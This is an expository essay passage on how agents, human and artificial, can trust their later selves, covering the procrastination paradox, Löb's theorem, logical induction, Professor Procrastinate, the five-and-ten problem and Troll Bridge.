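Imagine one agent for each day, for ever. Each agent can press a button or leave it alone. They all want somebody to press it at some time, and they don't care who or when. Each agent follows the rule "press the button unless you can prove that a later agent will". Agent 1 uses theory T₁, agent 2 uses T₂ and so on, and each theory proves that the next one is sound. Agent 1 reasons as follows:

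1. Agent 2 will press the button unless it proves in T₂ that a later agent will.
2. If agent 2 presses it, then somebody after agent 1 presses it.
3. If agent 2 doesn't press it, agent 2 has a proof in T₂ that a later agent will.
4. T₂ is sound, so in that case a later agent will press it.
5. Either way, somebody after agent 1 will press it.

Agent 1 now has the proof its rule requires, so it doesn't press the button. Agent 2 reasons the same way about agent 3, agent 3 about agent 4, and so on. The result is the procrastination paradox, in which no agent ever presses the button, although every agent has proved that some agent will.

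The argument depends on trust at step 4. If all the agents used PA, agent 1 couldn't take that step, because PA can't prove that PA is sound. No other argument would work either, because a proof that a later agent presses the button would also prove that the later agent fails to prove something, and a theory that fails to prove something is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, so agent 1 finds no proof and presses the button, completing the task because of the same distrust that kept the first agent out of bed.

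Yudkowsky, in *The Procrastination Paradox*, states the general result, which he credits to Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. Take an infinite series of theories that all include PA. If each one proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its statements are true. The standard model of arithmetic contains just 0, 1, 2 and so on, whereas a nonstandard model also contains extra "numbers" that are larger than all of these. In such a model, "somebody presses the button" can be true because an agent with one of the extra numbers presses it, but no real day has such a number. (The proof assumes that arithmetic can describe the list of theories, which seems safe for any list that a machine could use.)

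A finite chain avoids the paradox. In a chain of four agents using PA+3, PA+2, PA+1 and PA, the last agent has no successor to leave the button to, so it presses it. The other three correctly predict this and leave the button to the last agent.

### Trusting later selves to avoid harm

A middle way is for each theory to prove a weaker claim about the next, namely that it is consistent. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes an endless chain of such theories, from work with Paul Christiano. The theory Tₙ is PA plus an axiom saying that if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC (the standard theory of sets), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. For any particular *n*, a mechanical check shows that *n* does not encode such a proof, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. None of the theories can prove this for every *n*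 at once, and if they could, Löb's argument would make them inconsistent. Assuming that ZFC is consistent, they are all sound.

For some goals, an agent can accept a successor's proof as long as it knows that the successor's theory is consistent. Suppose the goal is never to destroy the world, and the successor proves that a certain action will never destroy it. If that conclusion were false, the action would destroy the world on some particular day, and a finite calculation could confirm this (assuming a computer could simulate the world). The successor's theory would then also prove that the action destroys the world, so it would be inconsistent.

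The same reasoning lets the agent with the figures stop for the night and trust its later self's proofs about them. If a figure is wrong, a finite check would expose the miscalculation, so a consistent theory can't prove the figure right.

But it doesn't help with the button. The successor's theory can be consistent and still wrongly prove that somebody will press the button, because no day's events ever contradict that proof. In such a chain, agents can trust their successors never to do something, but they can't in general trust them to do something eventually.

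Each theory in the chain is slightly stronger than the next, as with PA+3 and its successors, but the decline is much gentler here. Fallenstein shows that from some point on, all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength.

### The reflective-oracle version

The agents with the button fail in a similar way when they use probabilities instead of proofs. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program consults the oracle. When asked whether the probability is above some value, the oracle answers yes if it is above and no if it is below. If it is exactly equal, the oracle may answer at random. Random answers let the oracle avoid contradiction when a program asks about itself and then does the opposite, because the program then outputs 1 half the time.

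Let *b*ₙ be the oracle's probability that agent *n* or a later one presses the button. Agent *n* has to press it if *b*ₙ₊₁ is below 1, since waiting would then carry some risk. If *b*ₙ₊₁ is exactly 1, pressing and waiting look equally good, and the agent may do either. The oracle's answers have to fit together:

- If agent *n* presses the button, *b*ₙ is 1.
- If agent *n* doesn't press it, *b*ₙ equals *b*ₙ₊₁.

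Suppose some *b*ₙ were below 1. The probability that an agent after *n* presses can't be higher than the probability that *n* or a later one does, so *b*ₙ₊₁ would also be below 1. Agent *n* would then have to press, which would make *b*ₙ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every *b*ₙ must be 1, which means every agent is certain that a later agent will press the button, and none of them has to press it. If nobody does, each *b*ₙ still equals the next, as the oracle's answers require. The oracle's confidence about day 1 is derived from its confidence about day 2, which is derived from its confidence about day 3, and so on, without requiring an actual press on any day.

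*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents Christiano's probabilistic logic as a new approach to the problem that Löb's theorem causes, but this logic allows the same failure. Replacing proof with probability may remove an obstacle to self-trust without preventing agents from trusting themselves too much.

### Does the paradox matter?

Some people who have discussed the paradox think it contains an elementary mistake. A proof by induction needs a first case and a step from each case to the next, and the agents have only the step. Each agent shows that the button will be pressed if a later agent's reasoning is right, but no chain of such reasoning ends in somebody pressing it.

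This diagnosis seems correct, but the reasoning is valid in the agents' own theories, so an agent with this design would still make the mistake. The diagnosis does suggest a remedy, which is to ensure that handing over can't go on forever. For example, the first agent could set a counter to 30 and let each agent leave the button to the next only by lowering the counter by 1. One of the agents would then press the button by day 31.

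Deadlines and discounting also have this effect. If each day's delay reduces the value of a press by 10 per cent, pressing the button now is worth 1 to the first agent and waiting is worth at most 0.9, however much the agent trusts its successors, so it presses. But discounting changes what the agent wants. If the goal were for a good civilisation to survive, a discounting agent would count survival for some very large number of years as almost as good as survival for ever, which not everyone accepts.

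A third objection is that no real agent has infinitely many successors. Defenders of the paradox answer that people see immediately that somebody has to press the button, even in the infinite case. If a formal theory of reasoning doesn't capture this, it is an incomplete account of how people reason, and we have less reason to rely on it elsewhere. This answer is weaker than the replies to the other two objections. Many decision theories give odd results when there are infinitely many choices, and people's intuitions about such cases may not be a good test. The agents' confidence would also be justified if they made small errors. If each had a 1 per cent chance of pressing the button by accident, somebody would almost certainly press it eventually.

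The paradox is more useful for testing proposals for self-trust than for predicting how agents will behave. A designer who wants every self in an endless series to trust the next completely has to accept that these selves will believe something false.

### How it differs from human procrastination

The button agents and ordinary procrastinators both have a reason to leave a task to a later self, who turns out to have the same reason. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Rational procrastination* describes a Professor Procrastinate who has an important phone call to make but keeps playing Farmville.

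The professor delays because he values present pleasure more than future pleasure. The button agents have no such bias, and pressing takes no effort. They are indifferent between pressing and waiting, and they wait because the rule requires a press only when they can't prove that somebody else will do it. In current theories of procrastination, according to Jagga and colleagues, people put things off because they expect to be better able to do them later, but the button agents don't expect their successors to be in a better position.

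With a 30-day deadline for sending a package, the naive agent waited until the last day and lost 40 instead of 11. Button agents with the same deadline would also wait until the last day, but they would lose nothing, because they don't care when the button is pressed.

The forecasts also differ. The agent with the package predicts each day that it will send it tomorrow, and turns out to be wrong the next day. It could learn from this, though it often doesn't. The button agents predict only that somebody will press the button some day, so even a million days without a press don't prove them wrong. People sometimes make this kind of forecast too. Someone who means to write a novel "one day" doesn't clearly break her word on any particular day. Her case is closer to the paradox than the professor's is, except that she has a limited number of days.

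### When Löb's theorem helps

Real agents can search only for proofs of limited length, but this limit largely doesn't exempt them from Löb's theorem. Andrew Critch's 2016 paper *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves a version of the theorem for such proofs. Roughly, suppose a theory proves, for every sufficiently large limit *k*, that if a statement about *k* has a proof no longer than *k*, then the statement is true. Then the theory already proves the statement for every sufficiently large *k*.

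But Critch used the same theorem to show that two programs can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

The agent that kept its keys in a coat pocket could use the same idea. Suppose both of its selves follow the rule "use the hook if you can find a proof, within the length limit, that both selves will use the hook; otherwise use the pocket". The agent can see from the rule alone that if such a proof exists, both selves will find it and use the hook, so the proof's conclusion is true. Critch's theorem then implies that both selves will use the hook if the limit is high enough. Neither self has to predict the other from past behaviour, so the old habit of using the pocket no longer matters. Löb's theorem causes different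 trouble when an agent reasons about its own next choice, as in the Troll Bridge problem, which the next section describes.

### Changing what counts as a licence to act

Weaver's own solution still requires proof but changes what the machine has to prove. He adds the notion "assertible", which applies to any statement that has a perfect rational justification. The system can infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no rule for the reverse inference, which Löb's argument needs. With these rules, the system proves that all its theorems are assertible.

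The machine may then act whenever it proves that A is assertible. If its assistant has proved A, then A is assertible, so the machine can act without checking the proof. This rule also covers the two cases that the simpler repair did not cover. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the new system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

This works, but the machine still doesn't conclude that A is true. Its designers do, because they believe the original theory is sound, and they write the machine's rule for acting on that basis. This may be good enough for a designer, but an agent deciding on its own whether to rely on its morning self would have to adopt the new rule without being able to prove that it leads only to true conclusions.

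### Trust without certainty

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects to research on the Löbian obstacle on the grounds that few agents, human or artificial, insist on proof before they act. It points out that AI began to succeed when researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. Armstrong had already observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. If the agent with the table of figures were satisfied with 99 per cent confidence, perhaps it could leave the work for its later self to do in the morning.

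*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a reasoner that makes estimates from arguments that fall short of proof. Suppose it finds an argument that there is a second argument for thinking some number is large. A reasoner that trusted itself would raise its estimate before finding the second argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out. The estimates are defeasible, meaning the reasoner can drop them when it finds a better argument. The paper calls such self-trust plausible but doesn't prove that it is possible.

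Garrabrant and colleagues proved a positive result in *Logical Induction* (2016), which describes a reasoner, called a logical inductor, that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. It treats these probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on the statements, and sets them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. It learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to each possible value of a digit of π that is too remote to compute, so it does not need to do the calculation that Savage's bettor had to do.

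A logical inductor's present estimates agree with what it expects its later estimates to be. If *X* is the quantity in question, *n* is today and *f*(*n*) is a later day, then

𝔼ₙ[*X*] ≈ 𝔼ₙ[𝔼_f(n)[*X*]].

Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be 90 per cent or 30 per cent confident next month that a figure is correct, and it doesn't expect its later self to be wrong in any particular direction. Then it should be about 60 per cent confident today, the average of the two.

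A second property is closer to what the evening self needs. A logical inductor assigns a statement a probability of at least about 0.99, conditional on its later probability for that statement being above 0.99. So an evening self that needed only 99 per cent confidence could let its morning self send any figure the morning self was 99 per cent sure of.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that the reasoner can use its later probabilities only with limited precision. A later probability very close to 0.99, for example, counts as only partly above it. This imprecision prevents paradox. If the reasoner had exact access, someone could give it the sentence "your later probability for this sentence will be below one half", and no probability would be right. A logical inductor can settle near one half and remain unsure whether the exact value will be above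 or below it.

The main weakness of these results is that they hold only in the limit. The "≈" means that the gap shrinks towards zero as the days go by, with no guarantee for any given day. Feedback also gives only limited assurance. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's average error on a series of questions goes to zero if it can efficiently find out how its earlier guesses turned out before making the next one. That would cover the table of figures if the client reported every error promptly, but not the button, because no amount of waiting shows that nobody will ever press it.

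### When an agent would leave its later self alone

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust between an agent's selves at different times. One self trusts another if it would not want to modify the other, given the chance. This definition does not mention proof or probability. A property of the agent "tiles" if earlier selves trust later ones to keep it.

Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in. In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. If the world rewards the agent only for what it does and not for how its mind works, the agent never gains by modifying itself, because for every plan that includes a modification, a plan without it leads to the same behaviour. They find this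 unsatisfying because the whole plan comes from a single calculation, so the later selves do no thinking that an earlier self would have to trust.

In a second version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time and can get stuck like the agent with the keys. If it expects its other self to settle for the worse option, it does the same, and it would have reason to rewire itself if it could. Any theorem about trust for such agents therefore has to assume that they avoid such traps.

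In Demski and colleagues' main theorem, the agent doesn't know what its later self will do, only that it will choose by the same decision rule. With some further assumptions, this implies that the agent has no reason to interfere. They regard this kind of ignorance as essential to any realistic account of trust. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares had already described the hardest form of the problem, in which an agent has to reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is.

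Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their further assumptions are strong. Each modification can change only one later choice. More importantly, the agent must expect its later choice to turn out at least as well as it now estimates the best available option to be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. An evening self that could do this would already have settled most of its doubts about its morning self.

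The theory also works poorly for agents with limited computing power. It has the agent do what it would have committed itself to at the start, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet done much computation. An agent that followed them would bind its better-informed later selves to these early guesses. Demski and colleagues sketch several ways to let such an agent act on what it has since worked out, but so far they have only conjectures about these methods and no theorem.

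## Predicting a choice one has yet to make

The evening self in the report example put its chance of writing at 0.3, as it might have estimated the chance of rain, although writing, unlike rain, is up to the agent. An agent can treat its own future action as a fact to predict or as a matter to decide, and the two approaches sometimes lead to opposite choices.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers usually discuss this problem with a case that Holly Smith devised in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. In the version in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019), a professor is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, and nobody would review the book, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone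 less suitable will review it. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10 (he accepts and writes), 5 (he declines) and 0 (he accepts and doesn't write).

Possibilists think he ought to accept. Their argument has three premises:

1. Procrastinate can accept and write the review.
2. He ought to do the best he can, which is to accept and write.
3. If someone ought to do two things, he ought to do each of them.

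Actualists think he ought to decline, and they also have three premises:

1. He ought to choose the action that would turn out better, given what he would actually go on to do.
2. If he accepted, he would not write, and the outcome would be worth 0.
3. If he declined, the outcome would be worth 5.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), actualists and possibilists can agree about everything Procrastinate is able to do, but they disagree about whether accepting the invitation and writing the review is a relevant option for him now, given that he would not write it.

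The main objection to possibilism is that if Procrastinate acts on its conclusion and accepts, he brings about the worst outcome. Possibilists answer that he has a second, conditional obligation to decline if he isn't going to write. Another objection is that a friend who knows Procrastinate's habits should surely tell him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, replies that the friend ought to give whatever advice will do the most good, even if it is false, just as one might tell a contrary child to turn left to make him turn right. This makes sense for the friend, who can't make Procrastinate write. But Procrastinate has the same evidence about himself and still has to decide what to do with it.

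Actualism seems to excuse people too easily. It frees Procrastinate from any obligation to accept merely because he is unreliable. In a harsher example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, yet actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today.

Jackson and Pargetter's form of actualism also has the odd result that Procrastinate ought to accept and write when the options are whole courses of action, but ought to decline when they are just accepting and declining. He can't do both, but their answer, which *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, is that he can still do everything he ought to. If he did accept and write, it would be true that he would write after accepting, so he would have had no obligation to decline. To hold this view they have to give up the possibilists' third premise, and "he ought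 to accept and write, but he ought not to accept" does sound like a contradiction.

### What an agent can settle now

In a non-moral example from Christopher Woodard, Smith is afraid of flying. Her best plan is to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if she buys the ticket, she won't board. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether she should buy it. If the ticket costs 200 and has no other use, she would lose 200 by buying it. Her position is like the evening self's, except that her pessimistic forecast is correct. Michael Zimmerman, defending possibilism, replies that what matters is what Smith controls, and she controls whether she boards.

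But an agent may not yet control a choice she will make later. Douglas Portmore's securitism counts a course of action as an option only if the agent could now form an intention, along with permissible attitudes, that would lead her to carry it out. Suppose Procrastinate currently intends to accept the review and not write it, but would write it if he resolved today to do so. Then he ought to accept and make that resolution. If no resolution he could make today would last, he should treat his later idleness as he would someone else's, and decline.

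The condition about attitudes excludes actions that an agent can ensure only by believing something irrational. Suppose the only way Doug can ensure at 2 p.m. that he eats a healthy dinner at 6 is to convince himself, irrationally, that his life depends on it. On Portmore's view, the healthy dinner isn't one of his options at 2 p.m., and he has no obligation at that time to eat it.

Critics object that securitism still excuses people whose faults are strong enough to defeat any resolution. But it is a sensible guide to planning, because it has the agent decide whatever its present intentions can settle and predict the rest. The agent must still estimate how far its present intentions control what it does later, and it can get this wrong.

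The estimate can also shift while the agent is deciding. In Schwarz's story, the professor who has played Farmville all year reasons that his later selves will never make the phone call either. Suppose that calling now feels like a loss of 3, calling this afternoon a loss of 1, and never calling a loss of 6 in guilt. Waiting is then better only if he thinks he is more than 60 per cent likely to call this afternoon. He expects not to, so he should call now. But as he picks up the phone, he reasons that someone who is about to call now would probably also call this afternoon, so he can wait. Once he is back at his game, he doubts again that he will call later. Each option therefore looks better the more he leans towards the other.

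Causal decision theory gives him no stable answer, according to Schwarz. Evidential decision theory treats his choice as evidence about all his selves, so he compares losing 3 by calling with losing 6 by never calling, and calls.

This instability arises only if his forecast changes a lot when he picks up the phone. After a year of Farmville, picking it up once is weak evidence that he has reformed. If it raises the chance that he will call in the afternoon from 5 to just 20 per cent, waiting still has an expected loss of 5, so he should call now on the causal view too.

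But when the task is a book review that takes several days, on the causal view he plays Farmville whatever he predicts his later selves will do. If they would work on the review, he can leave it to them, and if they wouldn't, there is no point in starting.

### Intending to do what one may not do

Procrastinate might protest that he intends to write the review and isn't predicting that he will. Whether he can intend to write it without expecting to depends on how intention is related to belief.

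In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark sorts philosophers into three camps. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya identify an intention with a belief about what one will do. Michael Bratman and Sarah Paul deny that intending to do something entails believing one will do it. Paul Grice took a middle position, that an intention entails such a belief but isn't one itself.

Gilbert Harman also thought that intention entails belief, and he used this to explain why plans have to be consistent. It is irrational to intend to be in Paris at noon while also intending to be in Rome. If each intention brings a belief with it, these beliefs are simply inconsistent. Schwenkler's *Intention as Belief* cites Bratman's example against the view, a planned stop at a bookstore, which works like the earlier case of the forgetful man and his bills. Richard Holton has suggested that intentions, like beliefs,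 can be partial, so someone who isn't sure which of several methods will work can partially intend each.

If Bratman is right, Procrastinate can intend to write and still put the chance he will at 10 per cent. He then can't decide whether to accept from his intention alone, because accepting would be worth only 1 on average. If intending to do something requires believing one will do it, he can't sincerely intend to write until he believes he will, and it is unclear how he could believe this given his record.

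Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, defend a view on which he could. They think that an intention is a belief reached by practical reasoning, which means reasoning about what is worth doing. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be making a prediction, because she hasn't studied enough. She may also be announcing a plan, because failing will impress someone she likes. Velleman described the difference as one between accepting a claim so as to reflect the truth and accepting it so as to create the truth. Applied to Procrastinate, the argument is as follows:

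1. Whether he writes the review is up to him.
2. If something is up to a person, evidence can't settle whether it will happen, because his own decision helps to determine that.
3. So he should answer the question "Will I write it?" by asking whether writing it is worthwhile.

On this view, evidence that an action will be difficult doesn't oblige a person to predict failure. He can instead avoid temptation, strengthen his resolve, or conclude that the action isn't worth the effort. Only evidence that the action is impossible forces him to weaken or give up the belief that he will do it. In a 2015 book, Marušić used similar reasoning to defend people who promise or resolve to do things despite good evidence that they may fail.

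The weak point is the second premise. Procrastinate can decide today whether to accept the invitation, but his later selves will have to write the review, and his record is evidence about whether they will act on what he decides now. If a sincere resolution raises his chance of writing it from 10 to 30 per cent, accepting is worth 3, compared with 5 for declining. If the resolution raises his chance to 60 per cent, accepting is worth 6. He can't tell which figure is right by asking whether the review is worth writing.

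Marušić and Schwenkler allow some evidence into practical reasoning. A man deciding whether to go to the cinema should check that the film is showing and that he can get there on time. A long history of broken plans seems to count in the same way. Procrastinate can also act on both his intention and his forecast by resolving to write the review and asking the editor to keep another reviewer in reserve.

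### Taking the smaller banknote

Predicting an action is much harder to defend when the agent is choosing it at that very moment. In Smith's traffic example, Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She is about to change lanes, which is illegal there, without accelerating.

| | Changes lanes | Stays in lane |
|---|---|---|
| **Accelerates** | Second best | Worst: hits the truck |
| **Doesn't accelerate** | Third best | Best |

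Jones is driving behind a truck, and she will change lanes without accelerating. If she takes it as given that she will change lanes, she should accelerate. If she takes it as given that she won't accelerate, she should stay in her lane. But if she follows both pieces of advice, she drives into the truck. Smith concluded that an agent working out what to do now shouldn't take as given what it is freely doing now.

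An agent that reasons about itself by formal proof can find it hard to avoid predicting its own choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that wants only money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent knows its own program and the rules of the situation. If it can work out from its program that it will take the $10, then taking the $5 has a probability of zero. The usual way to evaluate the $5 is to calculate the agent's average payoff in cases where it takes the $5, but this now means dividing zero by zero.

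Using proofs in place of probabilities can lead to something worse. Suppose the agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe, since taking the $10 does give it $10. But consider the statement P, "if I take the $5, I get 5, and if I take the $10, I get 0":

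1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof and the agent takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.

The agent can prove all of this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. If it searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

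Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would be worthless, and the statement it proved is true only because the agent rejects the $10. The fault is in using this kind of "if" statement to decide what an option is worth. The agent hasn't made a logical mistake, so checking its work or thinking for longer won't fix the problem.

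The example is slightly contrived, since the program takes the $10 by default when its search fails. A fairer program would search for any proof of what the two actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and then take the action with the better proven outcome. It would take the $10, because the straightforward proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the situation becomes more complicated. If someone rewrites the rules in an equivalent but convoluted form, the straightforward proof gets longer, and the program may find a spurious one first.

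People also make odd predictions about actions they know they won't take. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. This does no harm because the odd prediction is about the worse option, whereas the agent with the spurious proof has an equally odd belief about the better option.

### Knowledge as a choice of responses

One response is to deny that an agent can know what it is about to do. This follows from Garrabrant's proposed definition of knowledge. A policy, like a strategy in the example of the robber and the safe, assigns an action to every possible situation. An agent knows a fact if it can make its policy depend on that fact in any way it likes. For example, someone who knows whether the sky is blue can follow the rule "press the red button if the sky is blue and the green one if it isn't".

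Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the fact in question is which one it takes. If it knew this fact, it could follow the rule "take the $10 if I take the $5, and take the $5 if I take the $10". No agent can follow that rule, so an agent with a real choice can't know what it will choose. An agent with only one possible action would pass the test, but only because it can't vary its response to anything.

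This still allows an agent to know a lot about itself. It can know its stamina or its record, because how it responds to these doesn't change them. It can also learn about an action after taking it. The morning self can know whether it prepared the evening before, and can write only if there is an outline, even though the evening self can't know in this sense whether it will prepare. Weaker kinds of knowledge are possible too, such as an indicator that is right in most situations but not all.

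Garrabrant points out that the definition has some strange consequences. For example, an agent can lose knowledge without forgetting anything, by binding itself never to follow certain policies. The definition also relies on what policies an agent "could" follow, and Garrabrant admits to being confused about what that means. It departs from everyday usage too, since most of us would say that the person who is sure to take the $10 knows that she will.

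It does, however, suggest a way to block the spurious proof. Researchers add a "chicken rule" that makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. Suppose the agent proved that taking the $10 would give it nothing. It can also prove from the problem's rules that taking the $10 gives it $10, so it could conclude that it doesn't take the $10. The chicken rule would then make it take the $10. "P is provable" therefore no longer implies "the agent takes the $5", and the argument fails. As long as its logic is consistent, the agent never proves in advance which bill it will leave.

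### The troll under the bridge

Abram Demski's "Troll Bridge", which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, shows that even a more careful agent can reason itself into rejecting a good option. The agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, an outcome worth −10. In the simplest version, the troll does this only if the agent crosses and the agent's logic, Peano arithmetic (PA), is inconsistent. Assuming that PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians do, the bridge is safe.

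This agent collects every statement of the form "if I do this, I get that" that it can prove, and takes the action with the highest proven value. It would take the $10 in the previous problem, because it wouldn't stop at the first proof that favoured the $5. At the bridge, let B be the statement "if I cross, I get −10". The agent reasons as follows:

1. Suppose B is provable, and suppose I cross.
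2. I can prove that staying gives me 0, so I cross only if I have proved that crossing gives me at least 0.
3. Running my program would confirm that I cross, so it is provable that I cross.
4. It is then provable both that I get −10 and that I get at least 0, so my logic is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
6. So if B is provable, B is true.

By Löb's theorem, B is provable. The agent proves that crossing gives it −10 and stays where it is.

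The decision not to cross is defensible. An agent that acts only on proof can't prove that its logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent is certain that crossing would end in an explosion, when one would expect it to be unsure. It also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing.

The agent also makes the wrong decision in the probabilistic version, where it chooses the action with the highest expected value. It gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute. A version of the chicken rule makes it cross if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. If it were provable that crossing gives −10, the agent would value crossing at −10 and staying at 0. It would then cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would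 blow up the bridge. So if the statement is provable, it is true. Since this implication can itself be proved, Löb's theorem implies that the statement is provable, and the agent stays.

This agent puts the chance of an explosion at 100 per cent, so it would refuse to cross even if it stood to lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion. If it put the chance at 1 per cent, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

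Limited reasoning power doesn't protect the agent for long, because the argument requires only that the agent eventually finds this proof and believes its conclusion. In a version of the problem for logical inductors, the agent faces many bridges in a row. It might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time and apparently learning that the bridges are safe, then find the proof and never cross again.

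Some readers think the agent's reasoning is sane because, given how the agent works, only a faulty version of it would cross. Demski answers with a chess example. A player sees that moving her queen into danger would let her force checkmate in four moves. But she reasons that only bad players put their queens in danger, and that a bad player would bungle the next four moves, so she rejects the move. She would have reason to worry if she had already blundered twice that day, but it isn't reasonable to treat the move itself as evidence that she would play badly after making it, because she is imagining the move to find out whether it is good.

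### What the repairs cost

Demski and Garrabrant doubt that it helps for an agent to remain slightly unsure of what it will do, for example because its hardware might fail. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it is facing the five-and-ten problem can still reason badly about the case in which it is. A hardware failure is also the wrong thing to imagine when considering an alternative. Suppose an agent always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray struck its circuits and made it insane. It would then expect disaster on the right path, whatever is actually there.

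A better fix is to make the agent occasionally choose an action at random. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, it soon learns what each bill is worth. If it chooses at random in 1 per cent of rounds, it takes the $5 in half of those and loses an average of 2.5 cents a round overall. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it might treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

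But an action taken once at random may have a different result from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and won't hire anyone who would steal. A single random theft might go well for the agent, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it. The agent could learn from this that stealing is profitable, even though the interviewer wouldn't hire it if stealing were its policy.

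Exploration fails completely at the bridge if the troll counts crossing at random as crossing for a bad reason. The troll then blows up the bridge whenever the agent explores, and a version of the same proof still works. For an agent that learns by trial and error and does no logical reasoning about itself, the outcome depends on its initial expectations. If it starts out optimistic about the bridge, it crosses, gains 10 and keeps crossing. If it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only at random and gets blown up each time, so it stays pessimistic. The logical agent ends up refusing to cross whatever it expected at first.

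Weakening the link between proof and belief can also get the agent across. If a proof of B made the agent more confident in B but not certain, the argument might fail. But the agent would then do better by reasoning slightly worse, and making it trust proofs fully would bring the problem back.

The remaining option is a better account of what "if I crossed" means. Perhaps the agent should consider only what crossing would cause, and ignore what it would reveal about itself. Crossing a bridge doesn't cause arithmetic to be inconsistent, so the agent would cross. But ignoring what a choice reveals causes problems of its own when the world contains copies or accurate predictions of the agent, since these tend to match whatever it chooses.

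The agent also has difficulty separating itself from the world. An outsider finds it obvious that taking the $10 would give the agent $10. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because the outsider has already divided the world into an agent and its situation, and can imagine putting a different agent in that situation. The agent doesn't have this outside view, so it has to suppose that its own program does something the program doesn't in fact do, which is logically impossible. Most existing accounts of "what if" questions don't cover impossible suppositions.

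### When the truth about oneself doesn't help

The evening self could have avoided its mistake by learning that it would write if it prepared. It is harder to find a fact about itself that would lead the agent to cross the bridge. If someone tells it that it will stay where it is, they are correct but give it no reason to cross. If someone tells it that PA is consistent, it can add this to its axioms and cross. But if the troll checks for inconsistency in the stronger theory, the same argument keeps the agent from crossing.

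The agent's belief "If I cross, I get −10" is true in ordinary logic, because the agent doesn't cross. The evening self's low estimate, by contrast, was an ordinary error, and one morning with an outline would have begun to correct it. The agent at the bridge can still stop after a thousand safe crossings.

This agent would have done better if it had never reasoned about its own program, because it could then have used past crossings to estimate the risk, and crossed. Procrastinate's pessimism also comes from thinking about himself, but it is based on years of not writing reviews, and he could start to change that record by writing one.

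## Resolutions, personal rules and identity

Professor Procrastinate predicts his own behavior accurately, but this doesn't get the review written. He needs a way to make himself likely to write it, and to know that he is likely to. People try to do this by limiting their later choices, making rules for themselves, and arranging their surroundings.

### Commitment devices and deadlines

A commitment device is something an agent does now to remove or penalise some of its later options. Suppose the sophisticated person with the cinema coupon, who settled for the worst film, could exchange her coupon for a ticket to the last film. She would value the ticket at 6.5 today and the worst film at 3, so she would give up to 3.5 units today to make the exchange. A naive person would give up nothing, because she wrongly expects to hold out for the last film anyway.

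Deadlines have the same problem. The naive agent with the package would lose 12 instead of 40 if it had to send the package by tomorrow, but it sees no need for a deadline because it already plans to send it then. The agents that would benefit most from a deadline may therefore never ask for one. The students in Bisin and Hyndman's experiment who wanted extra deadlines were probably not wholly naive, although some may have expected to resist temptation and wanted to avoid the strain of doing so.

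Having fewer options can leave a person better off. *Guard against temptation* (Gold, 2021) gives the example of a woman with a packet of biscuits. Before she starts, she would rather eat one biscuit than none, and none rather than two. She foresees that after the first she will want a second, so she eats none, although she prefers one biscuit to none both before and after the first bite. If she gives away the rest of the packet, or bets a colleague that she will stop at one, she can eat just one.

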